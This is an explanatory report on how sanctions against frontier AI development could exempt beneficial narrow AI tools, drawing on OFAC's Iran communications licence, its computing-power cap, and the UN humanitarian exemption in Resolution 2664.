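# Sanctions on frontier AI development with exemptions for beneficial narrow AI tools

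## Sanctions, licences and the kinds of AI at issue

Sanctions are legal bans on dealing with a country, organisation or person, which governments impose to change or limit what the target does. Some proposals to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that would outdo the best human minds in almost every field, rely on sanctions against states that refuse to join. The most detailed of these is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It would halt work on stronger general AI while preserving access to the beneficial applications that people already use. Doing both in a sanctioned country would require an exemption, a rule that allows certain dealings despite the sanctions.

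A hospital in a sanctioned country might want to buy software for reading chest X-rays while the country's government is building a frontier model, one that would match or beat the most capable general-purpose AI anywhere. The software won't help that project, but the sale might, because it can bring in servers with AI chips, a maintenance contract and visits from foreign engineers, and the ministry that runs the hospital may also fund the laboratory building the model. A ban with no exception would leave patients without the software, but an exception for anything labelled medical would give the laboratory a way to get foreign equipment and expertise.

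### What a sanctions ban does

The American system is convenient for showing the parts of a sanctions regime because the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs US financial sanctions, publishes plain answers about how they work.

OFAC's most severe measure against a single target is the asset freeze, or "blocking". Once OFAC blocks a company, nobody may sell, move or pay out anything the company owns that is in the United States or held by Americans, though the company keeps legal title. The freeze also covers any firm in which blocked persons together own 50 percent or more, even if no list names that firm. When OFAC blocks a whole government, the definition generally includes its agencies and whatever it owns or controls, so the freeze could cover a state hospital even if nobody had considered hospitals.

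Other bans prohibit kinds of trade and leave property alone. As of October 2026 the United States forbids most dealings with Cuba, Iran, North Korea and the Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk regions of Ukraine, but for Russia it prohibits only certain categories of goods and services. A halt agreement could follow the Russian pattern by banning the supply of AI chips, cloud computing and research services to the target while allowing the rest of its trade. Under a near-total embargo the X-ray software needs permission before anyone can sell it, but it may need none under a ban on a few services, unless the drafters described those services broadly enough to include it.

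Both kinds of ban chiefly bind US persons, meaning citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, anyone inside the country, and US companies with their foreign branches. Foreign firms may not cause a US person to break the rules, and under some programmes they may not re-export American goods either. Secondary sanctions go further by penalising third-country firms that deal with a sanctioned target, so a Swiss software company with no American staff could lose its access to US banks over a sale to the hospital. An exemption that protected only American sellers would leave that company exposed. OFAC generally holds that non-US persons do not risk sanctions for a transaction that a US person could make without applying for a licence, subject to the details of each programme.

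### How permission comes back

The laws behind some US sanctions programmes exclude personal communications, humanitarian donations, informational materials and travel from the ban, so nobody needs permission for them. OFAC uses "exemption" only for exclusions of this kind, although the word can also mean any rule that lifts a ban from a class of dealings.

A general licence has a similar effect at a lower legal level. OFAC publishes a permission with conditions, and anyone who meets them may use it without applying. The agency can amend the licence much faster than a legislature can amend a statute. That would be useful in a field that changes as fast as AI, but it would worry vendors with five-year maintenance contracts.

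Where neither covers a sale, the seller can apply for a specific licence, which OFAC grants case by case to one applicant for stated dealings. An official decides whether to allow the sale after reading about the hospital and the servers, and the hospital has to wait for that decision. With a general licence, the vendor can ship the X-ray software once it judges that the conditions are met, but it is responsible if that judgement is wrong.

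Leaving the judgement to sellers is known to cause over-compliance, in which banks or suppliers refuse legal dealings because they fear penalties or because checking costs too much. OFAC probably adds to the problem because it publishes no "safe list" of cleared parties and can change an unpublished interpretation without public notice. A bank that would earn a small fee on the hospital's payment has little reason to accept these risks.

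### Four ways to define what is permitted

Whatever its legal form, a permission has to describe the dealings it covers. It can define them by the parties involved, their purpose, a list of items or a measured threshold.

A rule based on the parties to a sale might cover sales to hospitals on a health ministry's register, or sales by vendors that a regulator has approved. Names are easy to check, and banks do so routinely. But the rule does not control what happens after delivery, and a registered hospital can pass a server to a laboratory as easily as an unregistered one can.

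Defining a licence by purpose comes closer to what the drafters care about. A licence for "software for diagnosing patients" would apply to any buyer and would not go out of date as new products appeared. OFAC's licences for transactions related to humanitarian activities work roughly this way. The weakness is that the seller must rely on the buyer's claim about future use, which the seller can seldom verify. This problem is worst for dual-use goods, which have both civilian uses and uses the ban exists to prevent, because the paperwork for an honest purchase looks the same as the paperwork for diversion, in which a buyer puts a permitted good to a banned use.

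Customs officers prefer a list of items because they can check a shipment against it. However, lists of software go out of date faster than lists of machinery. A vendor can replace the model inside a diagnostic program with an overnight update, and the fourth version of a listed product may share little with the first except its name.

A threshold replaces the description with a number. MIRI's draft, for instance, would cap the computation used to train any new model. Two inspectors who see the same records should agree on whether a model exceeds the cap, but no one can promise they would agree on whether it is "beneficial" or "narrow". However, computation is only a proxy for the capabilities that worry people, and as training methods improve, a model below the cap can do what once required a model above it.

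Real rules mix these methods, but each relies mainly on one or two. The UN humanitarian exemption of 2022 depends on who delivers the aid and for what purpose. Screening of Iraq's imports under the sanctions of the 1990s eventually relied on a list of goods, and US export controls on AI chips depend largely on measured performance.

### Frontier, narrow and tool AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the work of building stronger ones. Which models qualify changes as the field advances, so a legal text needs a specific criterion. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 could lead to one. It provides for a benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for frontier models, according to the law firm DLA Piper's briefing *“Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security” Executive Order* (2026).

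Narrow AI is a system for one task or field, such as reading X-rays or predicting protein structures. Tool AI is a system that answers or computes on request and does not pursue goals on its own. People often use the terms interchangeably, but "narrow" describes the range of a system's abilities, while "tool" describes how it acts. An exemption that conflated them would misclassify both general tools and narrow systems that act on their own. A chatbot that only answers questions is a tool, but it is general enough to help with a poem, a tax return or a laboratory's training code. A program that trades shares all day without a human approving the orders is narrow but not a tool.

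The property an exemption should require depends on the fear behind the ban. If the fear is that a system will act outside human control, it matters most that the exported product is a tool. Narrowness matters more if the fear is that exports will speed up the sanctioned country's frontier project, since a general assistant can help AI engineers with almost everything they do. Halt proposals rest on both fears, which is a reason to require both properties, but even that would not be enough. A program that only searches for better designs for large AI models, and only when asked, is both narrow and a tool, yet it is among the products a halt coalition would least want to sell.

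Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers (often many billions of them) that determine its output. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic step, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform at most roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in a number format common in training. At that speed, a thousand H100s would take about 10⁶ seconds, or just under twelve days, to finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the upper limit that MIRI suggests. Real runs take longer because chips seldom work at full speed.

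Inference means running a trained model, as the hospital would each time it fed in an X-ray. One scan takes very little computation. But chips that do inference can generally do training too, so a buyer could also use a server sold for inference to train models.

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a task. It makes "narrow" hard to define, because a company can fine-tune a general model on radiology reports and sell it as a diagnostic product that keeps most of the model's general abilities. Whether this counts as narrow AI depends on whether one looks at the product or the model inside it. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another so that it gains some of the other's abilities. A laboratory can therefore distil a foreign model without having a copy of it, because a permitted online service can supply enough of its answers.

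Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, are hard to fit into any licensing system. When a hospital downloads one, there may be no seller, payment or shipment for a sanctions authority to examine, and the developer cannot take the model back.

### A word that no longer marks the banned class

Official American usage is now an obstacle to the simpler approach of banning superintelligence and permitting everything else. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order takes its definition from the existing statute on AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that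 humans have set. The hospital's X-ray reader and a spam filter both meet that definition.

The change is also incomplete, which makes the word even less dependable. The order does not apply to statutes, and Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that old rules, contracts and grants keep their wording. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", and Giella found both terms on a single State Department web page. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition for Congress, but no report of a finished draft seems to have appeared by early December.

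Bills that would ban superintelligence therefore need their own definitions, and the existing ones differ. Sanders and Casar introduced one such bill in the US Congress in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The last part matters for open-weight models, which anyone can modify. The bill also bans less capable systems that have any of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. A critical article in Reason, *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), argues that the ban covers current models as the sponsors describe them. The argument looks right for frontier models. The ban would also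 cover a narrow program that searches for better model designs, but it should not cover one that only reads X-rays.

If Anyone Builds It's *Article II*, a set of definitions from an earlier draft treaty, sets a far higher bar, which only an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity would meet. Since no inspector could safely test for that, the draft presumes that unauthorised development beyond the treaty's limits is aimed at superintelligence, whatever the developer says about its purpose. In effect, the limits determine what counts as a violation, and the definition gives the reason for them.

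No government or institute appears to have published a sanctions exemption for narrow AI as of early December 2026. The summary by Sanders and Casar calls for export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world and contains no such exemption. In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill that the campaign group ControlAI drafted. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a domestic ban, restrictions on precursors and a first step towards an international agreement. MIRI lists economic sanctions and visa bans as ways to press states that have not joined an agreement, and suggests access to permitted AI as a reward for joining. An exemption would weaken that reward, since a state that can already buy the useful systems has less reason to join.

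The closest exemptions in force are older and unrelated to AI. The law firm Willkie notes that OFAC's general licences typically cover food, medicine and medical devices, on conditions that vary by programme. The X-ray software might qualify as a medical device under some programmes, but a model that forecasts floods or detects disease in a wheat crop would need a different exemption.

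## The US licence for communication tools in Iran

The United States embargoes most trade with Iran, but a general licence (31 CFR 560.540) lets American companies supply Iranians with messaging apps, video calls, phones and laptops without applying for permission. OFAC wrote it to help ordinary Iranians get round censorship and surveillance. It had nothing to do with AI, but it is probably the closest precedent in US sanctions law for an exemption covering software and online services. OFAC has had to revise it several times as the technology changed.

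The current text appears in OFAC's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2024), a rule that took effect on 17 May 2024. Paragraph (a) sets out what US persons may supply, (b) excludes some of it, (c) covers payment, and (d) lets OFAC grant specific licences for some of what remains prohibited.

### What US firms may supply

The broadest permission is for services "incident to the exchange of communications over the internet", or roughly, services that carry or support the exchange. OFAC's examples include email, video conferencing, online games, e-learning platforms, automated translation and web maps. The same paragraph of the licence covers cloud services that support any of these or any other transaction the Iran regulations allow. The regulations separately permit sales of medical devices, so if software that reads X-rays counts as one, an American cloud company could host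 it for a private clinic in Tehran.

OFAC says in its published answers that the licence's examples are illustrative, so a company with a new kind of service need not wait for an amendment if its lawyers accept that the service is incident to communications. OFAC has also decided a few borderline cases, placing productivity suites and desktop publishing software inside the licence and enterprise management software, such as a payroll program, generally outside it. A seller who bundles several programs must check each one, because any program outside the licence needs its own permission.

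Software must also pass a second test, based on how the US Department of Commerce classifies it for export. Commerce gives sensitive items a number on its control list and puts ordinary goods in a residual class called EAR99. OFAC's licence covers EAR99 software, mass-market encryption software (class 5D992.c) and published software that the export regulations do not apply to. When a US person supplies a foreign-made program from abroad, the test uses the class the program would have if the US rules applied to it.

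Using Commerce's classes saves OFAC from making technical judgements, and the licence's coverage changes automatically when Commerce reclassifies an item. These classes would be a poor filter for AI, though, because they depend heavily on encryption and very little on what a model can do. A developer who puts a model's weights online for anyone to download has generally published the model in the sense of the export regulations. An open-weight frontier model would therefore pass the same test as simple software such as a spelling checker, and only the requirement of a link to communications would exclude it.

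OFAC lists the hardware and some further software that the licence covers. The list, *Publication and Update of the List of Services, Software, and Hardware* (2024), has eleven categories, ranging from mobile phones, home routers and laptops to anti-virus programs, app stores and tools for evading censorship. Most entries have their own export classes. An exporter of a listed item does not have to decide whether the item is incident to communications, because OFAC has already done so (OFAC 2014). Sellers must make that judgement themselves for items covered only by the licence's general description.

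Paragraph (a) also lets US firms provide home-grade internet connections and lease capacity on telecommunications networks. Owners may send licensed devices out of Iran for repair or replacement, but technicians may not do this work inside the country. OFAC licenses spare parts for hardware in Iran only by individual application. A hospital could not use this licence to get a server with AI chips or an engineer to maintain it on site.

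### Buyers, payments and checks

Paragraph (b) bars a supplier from exporting a product that it knows, or has reason to know, is meant for the Iranian government or a blocked person. The one exception lets the government receive listed kinds of services and software that are publicly available at no cost. A ministry official can use a free video-calling app, but the ministry can't buy the paid version. OFAC does not explain the distinction in the rule, but presumably it exists because a provider could hardly keep officials off a free public service without identifying every user.

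An AI exemption that copied the free-of-charge rule would have a serious gap. A government laboratory could use a free general assistant to help its engineers, or collect the assistant's answers for distillation, without buying anything. Price is a reasonable stand-in for importance with email accounts but a bad one with AI, because companies give away systems that would be useful to a frontier project.

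The rule also affects institutions that have nothing to do with security. A state hospital generally counts as part of the government, so it could not buy a paid e-learning platform for its nurses under section 560.540, while a private clinic could. Sales of medicine and medical devices have a separate authorisation with its own conditions.

Other exclusions keep American firms from supporting Iranian business infrastructure. They may not sell commercial-grade connections, such as dedicated lines with guaranteed quality, or host websites for commercial entities located in Iran. According to OFAC's answers, the licence doesn't let them hire staff or keep a sales office in Iran. It also doesn't let American app stores carry Iranian-made software. Commerce's bans on dangerous end uses still apply, so a sale that OFAC permits can break the export rules.

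OFAC asks sellers to take "reasonable, risk-based measures" to avoid blocked buyers. If a cloud company's customer outside Iran offers Iranians a news site or a virtual private network, the cloud company has to check, from information it has in the ordinary course of business, that the customer isn't blocked and that the service is of a permitted kind. It generally need not look into what each Iranian user does with the service. If the customer instead offers payroll software, the cloud company must consider whether its support amounts to a prohibited export.

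This division of labour works because a news site cannot easily become something else. It is harder to apply to cloud accounts with AI chips, since a customer may run a translation service in the morning and train a model overnight. Even so, "ordinary course of business" might be a workable standard for AI if the drafters based it on the right information. Cloud companies bill by chip and by hour, so they already know, without reading anyone's data, when a small translation service starts to use a thousand processors.

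American banks may process transfers for permitted sales, but they may not debit or credit an Iranian account, so the money must reach them through a bank in another country. Any of these banks can refuse a permitted transfer, and this kind of over-compliance also makes the humanitarian general licences of December 2022 harder to use.

### From free email to the cloud

The first version, dated 10 March 2010, covered only services and software for personal communications that were free to the public. An Iranian could use an American company's free email account but could not pay for more storage. General License D, issued on 30 May 2013, added paid versions and hardware, with an annex of approved items. General License D-1 replaced it on 7 February 2014, clarified some points and allowed people to bring certain devices back from Iran.

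OFAC then kept D-1 in force for more than eight and a half years, until *General License D-2* replaced it on 23 September 2022. The new licence named social media and collaboration platforms, video conferencing, e-learning and automated translation, which had become common in the meantime, and expressly covered cloud services. It also dropped the word "personal", which had required companies to verify the nature of their users' communications, something a provider of encrypted messaging could hardly do.

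The U.S. Treasury (2022) presented D-2 as an update to its guidance to reflect changes in technology since D-1. But the immediate cause was the Iranian government's decision two days earlier to cut off the internet for most of the population, during protests over the death of Mahsa Amini in the custody of the morality police. OFAC can amend a general licence quickly, as it did here, but without a crisis it may leave an ageing one in force for years, as it did with D-1.

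D-1's wording was also open-ended. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) introduced its examples with "such as", so companies were not necessarily breaking the law if they offered something D-1 did not name. But a company that relied on those words risked being wrong, and D-2 would have been largely pointless if everyone had felt safe under D-1.

A list of permitted AI products written and revised on the same dates would have worked much worse. The February 2014 list would have come three years before researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the September 2022 revision about ten weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. For most of the time between the list and its revision, the exemption would have left out the products people most wanted.

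The opposite and more dangerous error is to keep exempting a product after it has moved into the banned class. Automated translation was a specialised product in 2014. Today a company can provide it with a general language model that also writes software, and the list would still exempt it as "automated translation". Drafters could limit this by giving each entry an expiry date, or by tying it to a measured limit on the model inside the product and requiring the seller to report when that model changes. The Iran list has no such safeguard, and its 2024 edition still names personal digital assistants, the pocket organisers that smartphones made obsolete.

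The May 2024 rule improved the licensing process. OFAC moved D-2 into the regulations and kept the item list as a separate document, which it can change by publishing a notice. It used this power the same day. The Federal Register (2024) published the old list, effective immediately, followed by a second version that would apply from 17 June and added a limit on computing power.

### The cap on computing power

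Since that date, US persons may send laptops, tablets and personal computers to Iran under the licence only if the device's "Adjusted Peak Performance" does not exceed 1 weighted teraFLOP. A teraFLOP here means a trillion floating-point operations per second. OFAC set the cap because it was concerned that someone could connect many increasingly powerful devices to make one high-powered computer. A halt coalition would have a similar concern.

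The measure comes from export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) introduced it in April 2006, after the countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods, had agreed on it. The formula adds up the contributions of a computer's processors:

APP = (FPO₁ × F₁ × W₁) + (FPO₂ × F₂ × W₂) + … + (FPOₙ × Fₙ × Wₙ)

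FPO is the largest number of additions and multiplications on 64-bit numbers that a processor can do in one clock cycle. F is the processor's clock frequency in cycles per second. W is a weighting factor, 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. Under the rule, vector processors are supercomputer chips that work on long rows of numbers at once. The Bureau gave them more weight because they come closer to their theoretical speed on real scientific work. Ordinary processors also handle several numbers at once, but their rows are too short to qualify. A processor that can't do 64-bit arithmetic scores zero.

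A Dell XPS 13 laptop from late 2020 with Intel's Core i7-1165G7 processor has four cores, each of which can do 16 operations on 64-bit numbers per cycle, so FPO is 64. At the processor's highest clock frequency of 4.7 billion cycles per second, that gives about 0.30 trillion operations per second. Multiplying by 0.3 gives 0.09 weighted teraFLOPs, less than a tenth of the cap. The graphics unit on the same chip can do about 2 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, but it adds nothing to the total because it has no 64-bit hardware.

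A gaming laptop comes closer. The 2023 Asus ROG Strix Scar 17 came with AMD's 16-core Ryzen 9 7945HX processor and Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090 Laptop graphics chip. The AMD processor can do 256 operations per cycle at up to 5.4 billion cycles per second, or 1.38 trillion operations per second, which contributes 0.41 after weighting. The Nvidia chip does 64-bit arithmetic at one sixty-fourth of its 32-bit speed, so its peak of about 40 trillion 32-bit operations per second falls to 0.62 trillion, which contributes 0.19 after weighting. The laptop's total is 0.60. Even if an official treated the graphics chip as a vector processor, the total would be about 0.97, just within the cap.

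The 40 trillion figure matters most for AI, but it hardly affects the score. Developers train and run neural networks mostly with 16-bit or even shorter numbers, because these models tolerate rounding errors that would ruin a long physical simulation. The Nvidia chip is at least as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in 32-bit. In theory, 25 of these laptops would match one H100, and a thousand could do the 10²⁴ FLOP of MIRI's upper limit in about 290 days. In practice they would take far longer, because machines on an ordinary network spend much of their time waiting for one another's results. OFAC's cap does not make this harder, because each laptop is within it and the licence does not limit how many an exporter may ship.

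The cap can also exclude the weaker of two computers. Nvidia's Titan V, a 2017 graphics card for desktop computers, does about 7.4 trillion 64-bit operations per second, half its 32-bit speed. A computer with this card would score above 2 and need a specific licence, although the card's 32-bit speed is little more than a third of the gaming laptop's.

The cap can still serve OFAC's purposes, because physical simulation, including much weapons research, needs 64-bit precision. The Bureau chose the measure in 2006 to single out the computers that matter most for such work. It replaced an older measure that also counted operations on shorter numbers. Cheap multimedia chips had become very good at these operations, so counting them overstated a machine's scientific ability by up to a factor of two. AI now relies on the operations that the Bureau excluded, and the same department's thresholds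 for AI chips do count them.

The 2006 change shows the risk of writing a number into an AI exemption. The older measure had been in use for more than a decade when the Bureau concluded that changes in computer design had made it outdated. A cap for AI would have to specify a number format, which new chip designs could also make obsolete. However, a numerical limit is easy to apply. Intel publishes Adjusted Peak Performance values for its processors and revised several of the lists in September 2026, so for a laptop without a separate graphics chip, an exporter needs to do little more than check a table.

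### Whether the licence covers AI chatbots

OFAC has not said whether the licence covers AI assistants. Its published answers on section 560.540 date from May 2024, a year and a half after ChatGPT appeared, and deal with payroll programs, keyboards and the use of Farsi but not AI assistants. The word "chat" in the examples of permitted services was already there by 2014, when it can only have meant people writing to each other.

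A company that wanted to offer a chatbot in Iran could fairly argue that the licence covers it. OFAC's own list of examples includes automated translation and web maps, which people can use without exchanging messages with anyone. The Treasury explained in 2022 that it included such tools because they have communication functions and often come with permitted products. The same is now true of AI assistants, which companies build into email, search and office software. If OFAC permits an office suite, it would be odd to exclude the suite because it can draft letters.

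The argument that the licence covers an AI assistant weakens as the assistant does more. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a program or analyse a company's accounts isn't exchanging communications in any ordinary sense, and OFAC's refusal to include enterprise management software shows that being useful and delivered over the internet is not enough. The exemption for informational materials, which protects news sites, is a doubtful alternative, because the Iran regulations apply it only to material that already exists in full at the time of the transaction, and a chatbot composes its answer after the user asks. The licence most likely covers a translation tool whatever technology runs it, probably covers an assistant inside a messaging app, and probably does not cover a standalone coding assistant.

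OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known American providers, have not tested this reading. As of 2025, neither included Iran in its published list of supported countries. Sanctions alone do not explain this, because both lists also omitted China, where no comparable embargo applies. But an unclear licence gives a company no reason to accept legal risk for customers whose payments are hard to collect.

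The phrase "incident to" would be harder to apply in an AI exemption. OFAC could use it for communication tools because communication is a recognisable activity, and most products either serve it or don't. A general assistant serves nearly every activity to some degree, so if an exemption covered AI "incident to medical care", it would be unclear whether that included a chatbot that answers questions from both doctors and chip designers.

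### The presumption of denial since September 2026

Until recently, a company whose product the general licence did not cover could apply for a specific licence with some hope of success. Paragraph (d) provides for case-by-case decisions on other communication tools and on activities that support internet freedom, and OFAC encouraged applications in 2024.

On 24 August 2026 the US government began a new sanctions campaign against Iran. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *U.S. Government Announces Operation Economic Outcast Targeting Iran* (2026), the campaign included the suspension of five general licences for such things as family remittances, conferences and academic exchange. On 8 September OFAC suspended more general licences, including those for overflight payments and emergency repairs, and a licensing policy on aircraft safety. OFAC's *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions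 Regulations General Licenses* (2026) lists both sets of suspensions, and section 560.540 is in neither.

The licence for communication tools still lost some of its value. One of the suspended licences had allowed American universities to teach certain online courses, including introductory science and mathematics, to students in Iran. An American company may still supply the e-learning platform, but the university may no longer teach the course on it. Those who had used the first five licences got 15 days to wind down their dealings. A vendor with a five-year contract to maintain diagnostic software would have reason to consider the risk of such short notice before relying on a general licence for AI.

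Foreign suppliers face a different uncertainty because, as part of the campaign, the Treasury determined that it may block anyone who operates in Iran's technology sector, even a business with no connection to the United States. OFAC has not yet defined "operating" in this sector, though Cleary Gottlieb notes that the term has included sales and procurement in other contexts. A Swiss company that sells Iranians a translation app can point to OFAC's general position that foreigners do not risk sanctions for doing what an American could do without a specific licence, but its bank may not be reassured.

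In its August notice, OFAC told people who lost a general licence to apply for a specific one. Seventeen days later, on 10 September, it announced in *Iran-related and Counter Terrorism Designations; Licensing Policy Update under Operation Economic Outcast* (2026) that it would consider Iran-related applications with a presumption of denial. It makes exceptions where the law requires them and in certain circumstances, such as a risk to life, limb or environmental safety. On the same day, it announced that an individual would pay $1,427,230 to settle a case over management advice to a leading Iranian software company.

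The new policy does not change the general licence, but it makes permission for anything outside it much harder to get. Before September, a careful company that misjudged what the general licence covered might have had to wait some months for a specific licence. Now it will probably not get one. It can still ask OFAC, through a separate procedure, for guidance on what the general licence means, but if the answer is unfavourable it has few other options.

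The exceptions would treat AI tools unevenly. A supplier of X-ray software not covered by the medical authorisation could argue that lives were at risk, and perhaps so could the supplier of a flood-forecasting model. The supplier of a model that detects wheat disease would have a weaker case, although the model may do as much good over a few years, and a supplier of school timetabling software would have none. Paragraph (d) still lists anti-surveillance software by Iranian developers as an example of what OFAC may license, but an American company that wants to host it must now overcome a presumption against licensing.

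## The UN humanitarian exemption of 2022

OFAC's Iran licence permits certain kinds of product and leaves each seller to decide whether its own qualifies. UN Security Council Resolution 2664, adopted on 9 December 2022, instead permits aid according to who delivers it and what need it meets. It covers asset freezes under every UN sanctions regime, including those on North Korea and Al-Qaida.

Relief organisations had complained about UN asset freezes for about a decade. A freeze forbids anyone to make money, goods or other resources available to a listed person, directly or indirectly. In parts of Yemen, Mali and eastern Congo, listed armed groups run the local administration, so an aid group that stocks a clinic there may have to pay them a road tax or deliver medicine to a health office they control. Either act could breach the freeze. *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action from the Unintended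 Effects of Sanctions* (Debarre, 2024), a review for the International Peace Institute, reports that, as a result, banks froze or closed accounts, suppliers turned down orders, and some aid groups stayed out of areas where the law would probably have let them work.

### What the resolution permits, and for whom

The International Committee of the Red Cross publishes the resolution's text as a teaching case, Konstandakis's *UN Security Council, Resolution 2664 on Humanitarian Exemptions to UN Sanctions Regime*. Paragraph 1 permits payments, goods and services necessary for the timely delivery of humanitarian assistance or for "other activities that support basic human needs". Lewis, Kapoor and Modirzadeh (2024), in *Res. 2664 and Counterterrorism Measures*, distinguish supplying and paying for aid work from the work itself. Paragraph 1 covers both, so it protects UNICEF's vaccinators, the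 bank that pays them and the company that sells them refrigerators. The Council did not define basic human needs and noted in the preamble that they vary with context.

The aid work itself must come from a recognised provider. UN bodies and other international organisations qualify, as do humanitarian organisations with observer status at the UN General Assembly, such as the Red Cross, and their members. A non-governmental organisation (NGO) qualifies if it has bilateral or multilateral funding and takes part in a UN response plan, a UN appeal or one of the "clusters" through which OCHA, the UN's relief coordination office, organises work in areas such as health and shelter. Employees, grantees, subsidiaries and implementing partners qualify only while they act in that role. For example, a local charity that hands out food for the World Food Programme has no protection under paragraph 1 when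 it runs its own soup kitchen. Each sanctions committee, on which all Council members sit, may add other providers for its own regime.

The list leaves out some genuine aid groups, as the United Arab Emirates pointed out on the day of the vote. Gillard and Alderson (2025) found in *Safeguarding humanitarian action beyond financial sanctions* that exemptions often exclude local groups that are not partners of the UN. Under EU sanctions, a local group may also need money from European institutional donors to qualify. A provider's exemption can therefore depend on a funding decision unrelated to its conduct.

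In paragraph 3, the Council asks providers to use "reasonable efforts to minimize" any benefit to listed people, including through diversion, but the exemption does not depend on those efforts succeeding. If a militia steals a truckload of flour from an agency that took sensible precautions, the agency has probably not broken the freeze. Debarre distinguishes such theft from "incidental benefits", the predictable costs of working in a place, such as import fees or support for a hospital that a listed group controls.

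Reporting requirements are light: providers do not need approval before a delivery or have to file a report after each one. The UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator, who heads OCHA, briefs each relevant committee once a year on the aid delivered, any money or goods that reached listed people, and obstacles. Providers should answer the Coordinator's questions within 60 days. The committees and their expert panels monitor the risk of diversion and write guidance for governments.

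### What it leaves in place

The exemption applies only to asset freezes. Arms embargoes, travel bans and bans on particular goods remain in force. For example, the Council's Resolution 2397 of 2017 bans the supply of machinery and electrical equipment to North Korea, under customs categories that include computers. An agency that wants to put a server in a North Korean tuberculosis clinic therefore still needs approval from the North Korea committee, which issued guidelines for such requests in June 2023.

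National trade rules create the same problem on a larger scale. Gillard and Alderson found that most trade sanctions and export controls require a specific licence for aid rather than exempting it. Rules on IT equipment and software do the most damage to aid groups' own administration, because American companies dominate both markets. The United States requires licences for products with more than 25 percent US-origin content, or more than 10 percent for some destinations. Until August 2025, the Commerce Department required a licence to send Syria almost anything above the 10 percent limit except food and medicine, even though US financial sanctions had broad exemptions for aid. An aid group allowed to pay for a computer could therefore still need a licence to ship it.

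The groups have adapted by buying non-American goods where they exist, or by choosing equipment just below the dual-use threshold. Both methods are legal, and a laboratory that wanted computing power could use them too.

### The regime on ISIL and Al-Qaida

The Council adopted Resolution 2664 by 14 votes to none, with India abstaining. According to the United Nations' *Adopting Resolution 2664 (2022), Security Council Approves Humanitarian Exemption* (2022), India's ambassador cited "proven instances" of terrorist groups exploiting such exemptions. She said that listed groups in her region had reinvented themselves as charities to evade sanctions, and that India had wanted stronger monitoring and reporting.

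China, France, Kenya and Russia, as well as India, had concerns about applying the exemption to the sanctions on ISIL and Al-Qaida, so the Council limited it to two years for that regime. The time limit affected a large part of the resolution's value, because the regime lists more than 260 people and almost 90 entities in 30 countries, and over 100 million people need aid in the countries where these groups are present. Debarre reports that one organisation's contract with a supplier for a future water project in Syria depended on the exemption remaining in force.

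On 6 December 2024, days before the time limit expired, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2761, which kept the exemption for this regime indefinitely. India had left the Council by then, so the unanimous vote is not evidence that it had changed its mind. The Global Observatory's *An Indefinite Humanitarian Carve-out for the ISIL/al-Qaida UN Sanctions Regime* (2024) describes the negotiations as fairly smooth, although Russia had wanted another two-year limit. Sceptics obtained some changes to the wording. Providers under this regime must now use reasonable efforts to "eliminate or in any event minimize" benefits to listed people, and the yearly briefing must also cover the effect on aid recipients. The resolution also refers to reported cases in which ISIL and Al-Qaida used non-profit organisations as fronts for moving money.

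The Council does not seem to have changed the exemption since. Under paragraph 4 of Resolution 2664, it applies to every asset freeze that the Council imposes or renews, unless the Council explicitly decides otherwise. The Council renewed its sanctions on Haiti, including the asset freeze, on 14 October 2026, and Xinhua's *UN Security Council renews Haiti sanctions regime* (2026) reports no such decision. Banks and suppliers therefore need not check whether each new resolution repeats the exemption.

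How the exemption applies to Iran is less clear. The UN Secretariat holds that UN sanctions on Iran came back into force on 27 September 2025, while Russia and China deny it, according to United Nations coverage of a later Council meeting. If the Secretariat is right, the restored asset freezes date from before 2015, when there was no general humanitarian exemption. Resolution 2664 probably applies to them too, since it overrides earlier resolutions that conflict with it, but a cautious bank might want official confirmation.

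### Four families of American licences

A Security Council resolution binds governments, which then have to change their own rules. OFAC announced its changes on 20 December 2022, eleven days after the vote. It added or revised general licences across more than 30 sanctions programmes, including some that have no UN counterpart. OFAC groups these licences into four categories.

The licences for US government business cover federal agencies and their employees, grantees and contractors. An NGO may rely on them for work that a federal grant pays for, including any share that other donors contribute under the terms of the award. The protection lasts only as long as the award. When the US government closed its aid agency, USAID, in 2025 and cancelled most of its projects, any group that had relied on these licences alone would have needed a new legal basis to continue the work with other money.

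A parallel set of licences covers the official business of the UN and certain other international organisations, including work by their contractors and grantees. It excludes transfers of funds that the sender knows, or has reason to know, will go to a blocked person, except payments for taxes, fees, import duties, permits and public utilities. Without this exception, an agency could not pay for electricity in a city whose utility belongs to a listed group.

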